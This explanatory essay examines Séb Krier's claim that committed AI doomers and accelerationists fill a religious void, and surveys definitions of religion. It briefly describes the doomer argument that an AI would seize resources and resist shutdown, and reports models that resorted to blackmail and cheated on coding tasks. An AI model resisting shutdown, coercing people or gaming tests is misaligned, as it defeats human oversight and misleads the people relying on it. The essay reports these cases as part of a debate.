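# Séb Krier's claim that strong views for and against AI fill a religious void

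## What Krier wrote and the dispute over AI behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it. Some people expect it to bring more wealth and health than any earlier invention, and others expect it to kill everyone. Observers have long remarked that the most committed people on both sides sound a little like religious believers. On 23 June 2026 Séb Krier, who leads AGI policy development at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave a psychological version of that remark in a short social media post. Krier wrote that for some people, whether they are for or against AI, the story they tell about it seems to fill the kind of gap in purpose that religion fills.

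Krier came to AI policy through law. He worked at international firms such as Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer and researched technology policy at Stanford, according to the Foresight Institute's short profile, *Séb Krier*. He was also head of regulation at the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, where, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier*, he led the world's first comprehensive review of AI in the public sector.

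Krier says he posts in a personal capacity, so the remark is not a Google position, but his job is still relevant. Google (2025) said publicly that AGI "could be here within the coming years", and Krier works on policy for its arrival. A critic of Google could fairly point out that someone in his position has an interest in making alarm about AI look like a personal need. But the remark also applies to enthusiasts, and some of the loudest run or fund companies in his own industry.

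The post had a small audience, with about 2,600 recorded views and some replies. It deserves attention because it makes several claims in a few sentences, and people who make one of them often assume they have made them all.

### The five claims

1. The point holds whether or not the beliefs about AI are accurate.
2. In some people AI fills a gap in purpose, and this happens among both supporters and opponents.
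3. Without AI, these people would fix on something else.
4. There is an appetite for grand, totalizing narratives. A totalizing narrative is a story about one thing that its holder uses to interpret nearly everything else.
5. This is not always bad.

Krier hedged his claim with "some people" and "in many cases", and he did not estimate how many people he had in mind. A single example, whether of a calm and well-informed pessimist or of a zealot, therefore cannot settle whether he is right. The hedges also distinguish his view from the cruder one that every strong opinion about AI is a disguised religious belief.

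An aggregator's summary of the post misrepresented Claim 1, about accuracy, as a charge that advocates ignore evidence. Krier set the accuracy of the beliefs aside because he wanted to discuss what holding them does for a person. Two engineers might read the same research and both conclude that AGI is dangerous. One stops thinking about it after work, while the other now has a reason to get up in the morning for the first time in years. Krier's remark would apply only to the second engineer, though both may have weighed the evidence equally well.

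Claim 2, that AI gives someone a purpose, does not imply claim 3, that the person would otherwise have found a substitute. Someone might live half their life without any great cause until AI comes along, much as a war gives purpose to people who never looked for one. A substitute would be inevitable only if the person already needed a cause before becoming interested in AI, and would have taken up whatever came along. This is the boldest claim in the post and the hardest to check, because nobody can observe the same person in a world without AI. The nearest thing to evidence would be what these people cared about before they cared about AI.

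The appetite for totalizing narratives (claim 4) would explain why the substitution happens, since people who want one story to account for everything will keep looking until they have one. But wanting a purpose is different from wanting a story that explains everything; a nurse, for example, can have plenty of purpose without a theory of history. Claim 5 softens the other claims, because if filling a gap this way is sometimes harmless or even good, then noticing it in somebody is not yet a criticism of them.

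### Doomers and accelerationists

Of the many people who are for or against AI, doomers and accelerationists most readily fit Krier's description.

"Doomer" is a common, often hostile, label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill or disempower humanity. The argument is roughly that developers build a system that is better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering. They cannot specify everything humans care about in a form a machine can pursue, so the system ends up with a goal they did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nearly impossible to reach once the system is switched off, so a capable enough system would gather resources and resist shutdown. People would lose control, and perhaps their lives, even though nobody gave the system a reason to harm them.

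Krier discussed parts of this argument with the economists Benzell and Fradkin on their podcast, in the episode *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. He recalled the old worry that a robot told to clean a room would put the baby in the trash. He said that getting AI systems to follow people's intentions has turned out much easier than he would have guessed a decade ago, and that he worries more about people misusing AI than about AI with bad goals of its own. He added that he does not consider safety "a scam". He granted that the point is hard to prove either way, since a doomer can always reply that a capable system would hide its aims.

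Some doomers think disaster could come very soon. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and said that almost everyone there and at its rival OpenAI saw a decent chance that their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) writes that people who seldom talk about AI began asking him that week how worried they should be.

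Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible and expect it to bring great benefits. Maréchal (2026), a critic, summarizes their argument in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*: if AGI will be able to solve all of humanity's problems, then building it quickly, with whatever resources that takes, is a moral imperative. On this view, each year of delay means that people die of diseases AGI would have cured.

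Some people expect very large benefits from AI. In *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, the historian Nils Gilman (2026) cites Elon Musk's forecast that AI will produce economic growth of 100% a year or more. At 100%, an economy doubles every year and is about a thousand times its original size after ten years. At 3%, it takes more than two decades to double once. Some hopes go well beyond economics. An account published by the Social Science Research Council describes a techno-utopian dream, popularized by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, in which technology first extends the life of the body and then frees the mind from it. In these stories, a period of upheaval comes before the paradise.

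Both camps think AGI is possible, often expect it soon, and believe it will change nearly everything. They disagree about whether developers can control what they build and what would be lost by waiting. Their shared beliefs are one reason others compared the debate to religion before Krier did. Henry Farrell, in *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay for The Economist, likened the rift to a religious schism. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) came out seven weeks before Krier's post and a month after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In it, the philosopher Émile P. Torres contends that the camps belong to one futuristic faith and that their quarrel may be a "clash of eschatologies", or beliefs about how the world ends. Torres is describing a body of ideas, whereas Krier's remark concerns a need in the person who holds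 them, which could accompany quite different ideas.

The two camps are on bad terms and routinely question each other's motives. Peter Clarke's essay *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* collects some reactions to a residency for people who want to make videos about the dangers of AI. (E/acc is short for effective accelerationism, the movement's name for itself.) The investor Marc Andreessen called the core of the doomer movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" funded by dark money. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, called the video campaign evil and predicted that the anxiety it caused would do more damage than AI products. Krier's explanation is gentler, since a need for purpose is nothing to be ashamed of, and he applied it to both sides. But it still only addresses why people hold their views, not whether their arguments are sound.

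Many people who argue about AI in public belong to neither camp. Merchant opposes the industry because of what the big technology companies are already doing, but he doesn't think AI will exterminate anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, separates AI safety from AI doom, since a person can want engineers to make these systems reliable without expecting human extinction. The argument can be bitter even when it involves moderates. A month before Pinker's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels.

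### Where the public stands

In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, the philosopher Sasha Mudd writes that humanity faces two incompatible visions, a Silicon Valley utopia and an incomprehensible disaster. Most people seem to accept neither. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults between 22 and 28 June, the week of Krier's post, how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% equally concerned and excited, and 9% more excited than concerned, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

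The 9% is a rough upper limit on the share of accelerationists, since someone who wants AI as fast as possible would presumably choose excitement, as would many people who simply like the products. The 52% is a much weaker guide to the number of doomers, because Pew's question was about daily life and did not mention AGI, and people have plenty of ordinary reasons for concern. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. People can seriously fear losing their jobs to machines without holding a view about extinction or believing a grand narrative. Pew's figures therefore don't measure the size of either camp, but they make it likely that Krier was writing about some members of two fairly small groups.

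In December 2022, a couple of weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. By the summer of 2023 the figure was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every Pew survey since. Public concern changed little in the three years to June 2026, even as specialists argued more heatedly. The wave of alarm after Coxon's resignation came later.

### Krier's other remarks on how people argue

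The June post was one of several in which Krier wrote about the people discussing AI rather than about AI itself. On 18 September 2025 he wrote that the concepts in the debate were confused, and that in ten years people might look back and laugh at them. His main example was treating future systems as self-governing beings, a new species that humanity must learn to live beside. He had once been more sympathetic to that view and did not rule it out, but he now expected AGI to be a range of models that many companies and states would build for different purposes.

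He developed the alternative two months later, in a post that a blog reprinted as *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025). He wrote that AI is alien only in the way that a stock market or a licensing office is, because each reduces the world to standardized inputs so that it can process more than any human could. He rejected the image of a single "Sand God". In his view, safety advocates look for human-like intent when they should look at incentives, and policymakers want one regulator for something as varied as the economy.

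This background matters for the claim that the point holds whether or not the beliefs are accurate. Krier set accuracy aside in June 2026, but he already thought that the usual picture of AGI, on which much of the talk of doom and salvation depends, was probably wrong. Someone who thinks that will naturally wonder why so many people find the picture gripping, while a doomer who considers it well supported will see much less that needs a psychological explanation.

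On 20 December 2025 he suggested, in what he called a "half baked thought", that different professions and personality types see AI through different lenses, and warned that he might be caricaturing them. The same blog discussed this idea in *The computer scientist and the engineer look at AI* (2025). The idea helps explain which facts about AI a person notices. His claim six months later about a gap in purpose is stronger, because it concerns why AI matters so much to that person.

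By September 2026 Krier was joking about how repetitive the discourse was. On the podcast, Benzell retells a similar joke of his about a panel of cavemen. One says fire is bad, another says it is good, and a third wins wild applause for saying we need to balance its upsides and downsides. Krier told the hosts that he was very tired of this and would prefer private meetings where people who strongly disagree could argue politely. The joke makes fun of the moderate too, so reading the June post as a plea for the middle ground would be a mistake.

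## When a view of AI becomes a totalizing narrative

A totalizing narrative about AI shows in how its holder interprets ordinary news. A woman who expects AGI within five years might learn in one week that birth rates are falling, that her city has elected a new mayor and that an old friend has started law school. If she is a doomer whose view has become totalizing, she decides that couples sense there is no future, that the election was a distraction and that her friend is in denial. An accelerationist with the same habit decides that robots will make up for the missing children, that the mayor matters only if he blocks data centers and that AI will replace lawyers. Neither considers ordinary explanations, such as the price of housing, the old mayor's record or the friend's interest in law.

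The definition concerns how much a person explains with the story, so it leaves out several things that can look similar, including the belief that AI is very important. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), call AI a normal technology but put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, so they aren't calling it minor. An engineer in 1910 could have thought electricity was the most important development of the century and still attributed a strike at the power station to wages.

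A totalizing narrative is also different from a confident prediction. One researcher may put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95%, treat it as a technical problem and never mention it at dinner, while another puts it at 10% and can talk about nothing else. Strong feelings don't make a view totalizing either. An illustrator who has lost half her clients to image generators may hate AI, with good reason, and have no theory about where history is going. Some people just enjoy dramatic predictions. A man may forward an alarming thread and watch the documentary, but the prediction changes little that he thinks about other subjects and nothing he does, and he still pays into a pension that he can't draw until 2060.

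### Shevlin's objection and Krier's answer

The best reply to Krier's post came from a colleague, Henry Shevlin, who posts as @dioscuri. Shevlin is a philosopher at Google DeepMind and associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge (Shevlin, 2026). Shevlin wrote that totalizing narratives are often true, and cited COVID, 9/11, the financial crisis, the fear of nuclear war and the world wars.

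The examples are somewhat persuasive. In February 2020, a person who kept steering the conversation to a virus in Wuhan seemed obsessed. By April, whether the listeners could leave the house depended on that virus. Anyone who had attributed the obsession to a need for something to worry about would have made a serious mistake.

Krier's answer had two parts. The first was that these events also led to conspiracy theories and counterproductive group identities. That is true, but Shevlin could accept all of it, because it concerns the events' harmful effects. The pandemic was real no matter how many people blamed it on phone masts. Still, people can be right about the size of an event and wrong about what it explains. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were as serious as people thought, but many Americans then came to see Iraq in light of them, although Iraq had no part in the attacks, and supported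 an invasion partly for that reason.

The other, stronger part of the answer is that something can be very important without explaining everything else. Shevlin's list shows that enormous events happen and that people are sometimes right to talk about them constantly, but not that the 2008 financial crisis, for example, explains most of the following decade. On this reading, most of the list consists of important events rather than totalizing narratives.

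The list is also selective, since it mostly contains things that happened. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) collects popular predictions of how technology would destroy civilization: nuclear war, toxic pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Nuclear war is on both lists. Shevlin can say the fear was justified because the weapons existed and governments came close to using them, and a skeptic can say civilization is still here. Both are right, so much depends on whether a "true" narrative is one where the danger was real or one where the disaster happened. Past failed predictions are also weaker evidence against extinction than they seem, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. They are stronger evidence against predictions such as mass starvation, which many people would have survived to record.

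The Second World War comes close to being an event so large that using it as the main lens is reasonable. In Britain in 1943, the war explained why sugar was short, why women were building aircraft, why the street lamps were off and why couples married in a hurry. Someone who looked for another explanation only when the war failed as one would have been right most of the time. A sensible person still didn't use the war to explain a child's measles. A main lens seems reasonable when the event causes most of what people use it to explain and they put it down when it doesn't. If AGI did what either camp expects, it would meet that standard at least as easily as the war did. But it hasn't done so yet, so even if AGI is the right lens for 2040, it may be a poor one for understanding today's news.

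A future danger can also deserve priority without explaining anything. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in ten years, stopping it should come before nearly everything else governments do, even though the asteroid wouldn't explain last year's divorce rate. Krier's answer works against people who use AI to explain everything, but not against a doomer who gives AI priority over everything else. Whether that doomer is reasonable depends on how good the evidence is that AI is dangerous.

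### Three checks on a text

A reader can use three questions to test whether a text about AI is totalizing: does the writer use AI to explain unrelated matters, does the writer sort people into sides, and can the writer name what would change their view? The first restates the definition, and the other two concern likely side effects. Someone whose story explains nearly everything must also explain why some people reject it, and usually points to their motives or ignorance. They must also explain contrary evidence, and may end up with a story that fits whatever happens. Many ordinary views have these effects too, as when trade unions sort people into sides, so a text that shows only these effects may be partisan or stubborn without being totalizing.

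The questions apply to what someone wrote. Whether Marc Andreessen is privately preoccupied with economic growth is unknown and irrelevant.

Morris (2026), in *VET*, a framework for analyzing public talk about AI, distinguishes narratives of doom, hype, denial and normalcy. The labels are unkind to some of the people they cover, but they give a useful spread of texts:

- **Doom:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods.
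- **Hype:** the statement of belief in technology and markets by Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.
- **Denial:** the case against any "responsible" use of AI by the linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney, Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*.
- **Normalcy:** the announcement of a new research organization by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

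Morris classifies narratives by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, or roughly whether AI is good, whether it works and where it is going. None of these criteria measures how much else a person explains in terms of AI, so a narrative of any of the four kinds could be totalizing.

### Unrelated matters

Of the four texts, Andreessen's comes closest to the definition. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that more technology can solve any material problem. In six sentences, he lists starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation and pandemics, and credits one invention with solving each. He blames environmental ruin on technological stagnation, citing the Soviet Union, and hostility to technology on a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign". He interprets the world through technology and markets together, and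 presents AI as their strongest form, calling it "our Philosopher's Stone" and a universal problem solver.

Andreessen does set limits. He says that techno-optimists are "not Utopians", that change happens only at the margin, and that material abundance leaves room for religion and politics. Meyer (2023) disputes the claim not to be utopian in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has a point, given that Andreessen also looks forward to a population of 50 billion, as many prices as possible falling to effectively zero, and the settlement of other planets.

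Yudkowsky and Soares put superintelligence ahead of every other problem, as one would an approaching asteroid, but they explain much less with AI than their book's title might suggest. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online material, Soares writes for both of them that job loss and bioterrorism are real issues in their own right, and that deepfakes call for quite different solutions from superintelligence. A writer with a totalizing story would have treated deepfakes as an omen or early stage of the larger danger. The two reject advice to campaign on these nearer dangers, partly because they think it dishonest to argue from problems they consider secondary.

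Bender and Muldowney begin by denying that AI is one thing. They call the term a "marketing gimmick" and advise readers to separate the technologies sold under it. One example is optical character recognition, software that turns images of text into text. They consider it useful, and journalists relied on it long before the current boom. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956, whose organizers needed a name to cover the varied problems they hoped to study. The term now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots. Since Bender and Muldowney don't think AI is a single thing, they can hardly treat it as the key to history. Their essay relies heavily on marketing as an explanation instead, and attributes much of mainstream opinion on AI to it.

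Other people dismiss AI by ignoring it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with the technology. That may be a bad mistake, but people who ignore AI are not interpreting everything else through it.

Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society, at a pace that depends more on people and organizations than on what the technology can do. They give the example of medicine, where enthusiasts say superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases and skeptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics about the trials, then ask whether anyone could speed up testing. They attribute the delay to regulation and safety, not to AI.

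### Sides

In a section headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says that techno-optimists have enemies, and that these are bad ideas, not bad people. He lists existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics, social responsibility, bureaucracy and central planning among them, which groups people who worry about existential risk with environmentalists and Soviet planners. He then describes the people who hold these ideas as captured, and says resentment has given them mistaken values. On AI he goes further, and says it is "a form of murder" when people die whom AI could have saved had it not been slowed down.

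The manifesto also has the form of a creed. More than a hundred statements begin with "We believe", the words that open the Nicene Creed in many churches. Andreessen says he is here "to bring the good news", which is what "gospel" means. He asks where we came from and where we are going, and invites the unconverted to join. He finishes with a list of patron saints and promises that anyone who reads their work will become a techno-optimist. Guillaume Verdon's Beff Jezos account is first on the list.

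The significance of this religious language is less clear. Manifestos normally declare things without arguing for them, and Andreessen's saints include Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in a novel, so he is presumably having some fun. The language shows what style he chose, not what the beliefs do for him or for any reader. His firm has not disowned the manifesto, though, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

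Yudkowsky and Soares accuse the AI companies of running a "reckless suicide race". But they also print an endorsement of their book from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who directed the US military's AI center, even though he says he is skeptical that the current path leads to extinction. Writers who divided the world into believers and enemies would probably have left him out.

Bender and Muldowney leave less room between the sides, calling the middle ground "untenable" and saying that occupying it means "carrying water for these clearly bad actors". They add that they aren't criticizing users' personal ethics and that not everyone has the habits they describe. Still, almost any objection can be classed as one of their six habits (defensiveness, righteousness, whataboutism, tone policing, wishcasting and exceptionalism). A doctor's claim that chatbots help patients with no other source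 of advice could count as righteousness, and her claim that she checks every answer herself would count as exceptionalism. Some of these objections might still be correct.

Kapoor and colleagues chart people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They place themselves in the quadrant that takes both seriously. This makes their own position look good, since few people would describe themselves as not taking something seriously. But they credit defenders of the status quo with being good at finding bottlenecks, and they hope to work with organizations in the other quadrants. A year earlier, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) looked for points of agreement with a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

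Moderates also have their motives explained to them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that the earlier essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish. Whether such a motive counts against a belief is a separate question from whether the belief is totalizing.

### What would change the view

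In 2023, a writer for HumanProgress asked by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong if doom had not arrived. It was a good question, but the writer answered for him that he never would, and called him a "doomsday cultist". The question also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's later book with Soares well. They make a conditional claim, that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence, so years in which nobody builds it don't test the claim. Building it and surviving would refute them, but too late for the answer to be useful. They need to say what people should expect to see before it is built.

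*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's view is unfalsifiable. Barnett and his colleagues founded an AI company, Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics think its work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will give AI systems alien drives. They offer six kinds of evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, a model that cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They also say that friendly behavior is weak evidence of friendly motives, because companies train their systems to sound friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that the bad behavior is rare and looks human rather than alien, noting that Hitler was human. They compare suspicion of friendly behavior to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone,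 which nobody takes seriously without a specific reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly give an incident of serious misbehavior far more weight than a friendly conversation, but they should still give friendly conversations some weight. Suppose serious misbehavior would turn up in 1% of tests if they were right about alien drives, and in 0.1% if they were wrong. One incident would then multiply the odds in their favor by ten, while one clean test, such as a friendly conversation, would lower those odds by only about 1%. On these numbers, about 250 independent clean tests would cancel one incident.

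Their defenders answer that the most dangerous behavior may not appear until a system is capable enough to succeed at it. That is a sensible reason to treat early evidence as weak, but it applies to evidence of blackmail as well as evidence of good behavior. Better evidence could come from the period just before superintelligence. A reviewer for Lawfare says the book's thesis depends on three open questions: what happens in that period, how hard it is to give AI the right goals, and whether an AI with the wrong goals would win. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stretch in which systems can resist control in some circumstances and not others. If developers repeatedly found and fixed failures during that stretch, the book's claim that humanity gets only one try would look much weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares are already open to correction on timing. They hope that the laboratory heads who expect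 AI to outperform human researchers within one to four years are wrong, but say they do not know.

Andreessen promises to test ideas empirically, but some of his claims would be hard to test. He writes that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology "in the context of a properly free market". If AI put half the country out of work, a loyal reader could reply that the market had not been properly free. He also says that techno-optimists can invent a solution to any real-world problem, but gives no deadline, so a reader could say of any unsolved problem that the solution hasn't been invented yet. HumanProgress made the same complaint about Yudkowsky's claims of doom.

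Bender and Muldowney ask people who use these tools for evidence that the tools work as advertised, so they accept that a tool could turn out to work. They are warier of appeals to AI's scientific successes, which they say usually rest on press coverage that obscures what technology the scientists used. Anyone can check that claim case by case. Better performance would not answer their whole objection, because much of it concerns the companies and the harms. A person can reasonably object to how a company behaves even if its product works well. Psychologists who study moral opposition to AI ask people directly whether they would still object if the harms were absent.

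Kapoor and colleagues go furthest in naming a test of their view. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself. To test that assumption, the group plans to give AI agents long, open-ended research tasks and repeat the exercise as models improve. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents produced. If reviewers began accepting them, the group would have to revise its claim about the gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended work. Their claim about bottlenecks is harder to test, because they could explain slow change in medicine by saying that the bottlenecks held and fast change by saying that someone removed them. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance how quickly a new drug would need to reach patients for them to conclude that they had been wrong.

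## What would make a belief about AI religious

Whether a belief about AI is religious depends on what religion is, and scholars have never agreed on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* quotes one of them, Paul Griffiths, who says their discussions suggest that "hardly anyone has any idea what they are talking about". AI advocacy counts as a religion under some of their definitions but not others.

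### Three kinds of definition

A substantive definition identifies a religion by its content, such as belief in gods or the supernatural. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed a minimal one, "belief in spiritual beings". He deliberately made it easy to meet because Europeans often said that the peoples they had colonized had no religion at all. But his definition excludes forms of Buddhism that have no gods. A century later the anthropologist Clifford Geertz instead required ideas about "a general order of existence", which can include karma and the Dao. Broadening the definition makes it harder to exclude nations and economies, since these are also orders that nobody can see. The philosopher Kevin Schilbrack therefore requires something "superempirical", meaning that people can't observe it and that nothing observable produced it.

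A functional definition identifies a religion by what it does for people, such as giving them purpose, order and community. The sociologist Émile Durkheim defined a religion in 1912 as a system of practices that unites people in a single moral community. He added that the practices concern sacred things, but a group can treat almost anything as sacred, including a flag. The theologian Paul Tillich defined a religion in 1957 as whatever dominant concern organizes a person's values. Unlike Durkheim's definition, Tillich's can apply to someone without a community, such as a hermit.

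The sociologist Thomas Luckmann went further than either in *The Invisible Religion* (1967). He held that people are religious whenever they rise above their biology and acquire a self and a view of the world, which everyone does. Peter Berger, who had written a book with him, objected that this definition made being religious the same as being human.

Functional definitions can also be narrower than substantive ones. A Thai villager who wears an amulet and stays out of the forest for fear of evil spirits has a belief that Tylor would call religious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Durkheim would call it magic and Tillich would call it an everyday concern.

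Family-resemblance definitions identify a religion by several features rather than a single defining one. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that each game resembles some others, though no one feature is common to all games. The encyclopedia applies this idea to religion with an illustrative list of five features: belief in superempirical beings or powers, ethical norms, worship rituals, expected benefits from taking part, and a community that sees itself as distinct. A way of life with all five is a typical religion, one with three is a borderline case, and one with two is at most a "quasi-religion". A stricter version requires the superempirical belief.

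### Five hard cases

The definitions differ most on things that resemble religion in only some ways. The table shows how each definition applies to four familiar cases and to Way of the Future, a church an engineer founded to worship AI.

| Case | Substantive | Functional | Three of the five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football fandom | No | Yes, for the most devoted fans | Borderline |
| Nationalism | No | Yes | Yes |
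| Marxism | No | Yes, for committed Marxists | Yes |
| Non-theistic Buddhism | No for Tylor, yes for Geertz | Yes | Yes |
| Way of the Future | Doubtful | Unclear | Borderline |

A devoted football fan may plan a wedding around the fixture list and would never switch clubs. Fandom has norms, a community and the pleasure of belonging, and it has a fourth feature on the list if singing in the stands counts as worship. Nationalism has every feature except the superempirical belief, and its rituals include ceremonies at war memorials. The same is true of Marxism, if parades and Lenin's tomb count as ritual. The encyclopedia quotes the scholar Trevor Ling, who thought the literature calling Marxism a religion was too large to dismiss easily. That literature shows that many writers have found a functional definition useful. It doesn't show that Marxists believe in anything supernatural, and Marx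 himself thought he had found laws of economics.

The anthropologist Melford Spiro applied Tylor's definition strictly and concluded that Theravada Buddhism is not a religion. He saw nothing insulting in this. In debates about AI, calling a belief religious is usually an insult, which is one reason people argue over the word.

The AI church Way of the Future ought to be the easy case, since its founder said it was a religion. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, tells its story in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, a piece from his book *Tech Agnostic*. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, filed to register the church with the US tax authorities and promised the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2017 he said this would not be a god that makes lightning, but asked what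 else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its last $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund. In November 2023 he announced a relaunch and said a couple of thousand people were joining him.

Levandowski's god would be an observable computer built by engineers, so it fails Schilbrack's test. It isn't a spirit in Tylor's sense either. Whether the church passes a functional test depends on what it did for its members. Filing a form with the tax authorities doesn't unite them in a moral community, so the church may count as less of a religion on this test than a football club does.

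Mormon Transhumanism is a clearer case. Its leading theologian, Lincoln Cannon, told Epstein that in his mind the Christian resurrection is "the same thing" as the singularity, the theorized moment when AI surpasses human intelligence. Cannon's faith already counts as a religion on any of these definitions, and he sees technology as a way to fulfill its old promise of resurrection.

### What Krier's claim needs

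Krier said that AI advocacy seems to fill the same kind of gap as religion for some people, not that it is a religion. This requires that religion give people purpose and that a view about AI be able to do the same, but nobody has to worship a machine or believe in anything superempirical. The claim therefore needs only the functional sense of religion, and Tillich's version fits best because it concerns what gives one person's life direction. A doomer who works alone and has never met another could match Krier's description without belonging to any moral community.

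A definition broad enough to include AI advocacy may include almost any serious commitment. A swimmer who trains for the Olympics from the age of nine has a dominant concern, and so do many surgeons, parents and climate campaigners. Scholars using functional definitions have described capitalism and celebrity fandom as religious. One writer has counted white supremacy as a religion, and another has counted anti-racism as one. If the word applies to both of those, readers learn very little about AI doom when it is called a religion too.

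Oxford Political Review's *When AI Becomes the Absolute* (2026) runs into this difficulty. It treats religion today more as a mode of experience than as a system of doctrines, authorities and rituals, and finds religious ways of thinking in how people talk about AI. That view of religion may fit much modern spirituality, but people also feel fear and hope about a medical scan, so those feelings alone don't make a belief about AI religious.

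The broadest definitions of religion undermine Krier's claim. If everyone is religious by definition, as Luckmann held, then nobody has a religious void for AI to fill. Defining religion as whatever orients a person's life also guarantees that every culture has it, so finding it in every culture is not a discovery. Krier's claim depends on religion giving some people something that others lack. It would be clearer to say that AI gives some people a purpose they didn't have before. The comparison with religion then suggests that AI does this through a story about where the world is heading and what part a person can play in it.

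### The claim that AI movements are religions

Many scholars and critics make a much stronger claim than Krier did. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2016 that new religions now come more from Silicon Valley than from churches or sects, according to The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026). On his account, people will make a god rather than find one, using data-processing systems that nobody can understand.

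Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already made a more careful comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He read popular science books on robotics and AI beside early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, and found three elements in both: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In *Blessed by the Algorithm* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler studied social media posts by people who used that phrase when a platform's software seemed to favor them. Some of them were surely joking, so the posts are better evidence about language than about belief.

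In *Artificial Religion*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) argues that AI has a cultural "grammar" of religious patterns and existential longings that people often fail to notice. This could be true even if there were no AI religion. For example, an atheist engineer raised in a culture shaped by Christianity may expect history to have a direction and an ending without ever joining a religious group. In his endorsement of the book, Geraci goes further and calls "the religion of artificial intelligence" a major driver of this century's culture.

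The Heidelberg scholar Inken Prohl argues in *AI and Religion* (2026) that AI has long since become a religion because the ways people discuss and use it have structures typical of religions, not because people worship machines. One of her examples is Sam Altman's description of AI as a "magical intelligence in the sky".

The best-known version comes from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider a single bundle:

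- **Transhumanism:** using technology to take people beyond human limits, such as aging.
- **Extropianism:** an early, libertarian form of transhumanism.
- **Singularitarianism:** the belief that the singularity is coming and is worth bringing about.
- **Cosmism:** the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.
- **Rationalism:** a community, which Yudkowsky founded, that tries to reason better.
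- **Effective altruism:** a movement to do as much good as possible, using evidence.
- **Longtermism:** the view that effects on the far future matter enormously in ethics.

In their research paper, Gebru and Torres ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, a question that DAIR, Gebru's institute, also takes up in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They answer that the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies motivates much of the race to build AGI, though they don't deny that companies want profit. Torres, a former transhumanist, made the religious claim in 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, arguing that a group of twentieth-century atheists found their lives lacking the meaning, purpose and hope that religion had provided, and invented a secular religion in response. This is much like Krier's claim, applied to the origin of a whole movement.

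Maréchal reports that some colleagues find the acronym off-putting, and instead calls the same beliefs an "AI cult", which is an insulting term.

### The last things

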